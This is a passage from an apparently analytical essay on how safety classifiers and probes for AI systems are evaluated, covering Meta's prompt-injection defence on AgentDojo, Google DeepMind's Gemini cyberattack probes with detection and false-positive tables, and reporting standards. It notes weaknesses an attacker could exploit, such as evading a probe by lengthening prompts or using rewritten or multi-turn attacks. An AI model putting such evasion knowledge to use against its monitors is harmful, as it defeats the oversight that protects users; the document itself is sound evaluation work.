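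Meta's results therefore support the claim that the package stops most known injections in AgentDojo but makes the agent somewhat worse at its work. Supporting the claim that it can serve as the last line of defence would require tests with adaptive attacks on the whole package, and an FPR well below 1% on harmless agent traffic.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed with Gemini. Their paper comes closest to reporting everything on the list for test data. They measured nine error rates on separate kinds of prompts, set thresholds on validation data from different sources than the test data, and stated how much weight they gave each error. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with a simpler probe and a language model used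 as a classifier. "Rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model turned into stories.

| | Selected probe | Simpler attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| FPR, very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| FPR, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 10.1% | 14.1% |
| FPR, harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 3.3% | 19.7% |
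| TPR, short attacks | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| TPR, very long attacks | 97% | 12% | 94% |
| TPR, attacks over several turns | 74% | 64% | 86% |
| TPR, published jailbreaks | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| TPR, rewritten attacks | 58% | 57% | 79% |
| Weighted test error | 2.6% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

The weighted error in the last row is similar for both probes, although the simpler one, which was trained only on short prompts, misses 88% of very long attacks. Tests on short prompts alone would have given no reason to prefer either probe, and an attacker could have evaded the simpler one by lengthening the prompt.

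The table has no error bars, and some rates come from few examples. All the FPRs for harmless security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so that set probably had 61 conversations. The selected probe's 11.5% would then be 7 of 61, with a confidence interval of about 5% to 22%. The hard-negative results are therefore imprecise, but only a very large error would bring them close to the rates on ordinary prompts.

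With an FPR of 0.7% and one harmful prompt in 10,000, about 1.3% of the selected probe's flags would be correct. At this threshold, the probe is unsuitable for blocking on its own and much better suited to the first stage of a cascade, which the researchers also tested. Its weaknesses in that role are its TPRs of 74% on multi-turn attacks and 58% on rewritten attacks.

Kramár and colleagues built the rewritten attacks in a single step, after a more elaborate search that used feedback did no better. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The main text gives no flag rate for the probes in production and doesn't describe what happens to a flagged user. The results support using probes as a first check that takes little compute and choosing one design over another, but they are not an evaluation of the system that now protects Gemini.

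### The burden on small groups

Testing on tens of thousands of harmless items should be feasible for a university group, since public chat logs are free and small classifiers need little compute. The group would have to check labels mostly on the items that the classifier flags, and at an FPR of 0.1%, 30,000 harmless prompts produce about 30 flags. Abbasi and colleagues, a team of three, ran most of their detectors on ordinary processors and one language model on a single graphics card, and they published their code and results.

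Adaptive attacks take more work to run, and most academics can't get production traffic. A group that can't test with either can still make a research claim, which under this list requires little more than an AUROC, a confidence interval and a word-count baseline. The stricter requirements apply to claims that a classifier is ready for deployment, which usually come from companies that have the data to support them.

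### Secrecy about thresholds and traffic

Companies have reasons to withhold details. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out proprietary information, preliminary analyses and anything that could help attackers. Mariaccia and colleagues complain that outside researchers can't test how robust the leading companies' monitoring systems are because they have no access to them.

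Developers can keep the threshold secret. The scale is arbitrary, so a reader gains nothing from learning that a filter flags scores above 0.83, but an attacker who can see scores might be able to use that number. Readers need the TPR and FPR at that threshold, which give an attacker little help. A TPR for each kind of attack is more sensitive, because it shows which kinds get through.

Still, the companies' own publications suggest that much of the secrecy is unnecessary. Anthropic published a flag rate from production but few detection rates by type of attack, while Google DeepMind published detection rates by type of attack but no production flag rate. Their systems are broadly similar, yet each company considered it safe to release what the other withheld. If publishing a breakdown would help attackers, a company can show it to outside testers instead and let them confirm the totals.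 Such arrangements already exist, since Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of their filter.

### Tuning to the standard number

If every paper reports the TPR at an FPR of 1%, developers will optimise for it. Some of that is harmless, since a better TPR at 1% often means a better TPR at nearby FPRs. But a classifier can do well at 1% and poorly at 0.1%. PromptShield's TPR, for example, fell from 95% to 65% between those two rates. If only the TPR at 1% were rewarded, developers would have little reason to improve it at 0.1%.

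Selecting a classifier by its test-set score inflates the reported result. Suppose a group trains 100 versions of a classifier that all have a true TPR of 80%, and chance moves each measured value by about three points. The best of the 100 will show a TPR of around 87%. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe and avoided this problem by choosing the version with the lowest error on validation data. The version that did best on the test set was often much better than the one they had chosen, which suggests how much selecting on the test set could inflate a reported result.

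Developers have less room for tuning if they report results at several FPRs fixed in advance, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, than at one standard FPR, provided the test set is large enough to measure the lowest. They should also report results at the FPR at which the classifier will run, even if it is an awkward number like 0.04%. Testing on data the developers have never seen protects against the tuning that is still possible, and for a deployed filter, next month's traffic can be used this way to measure the FPR.
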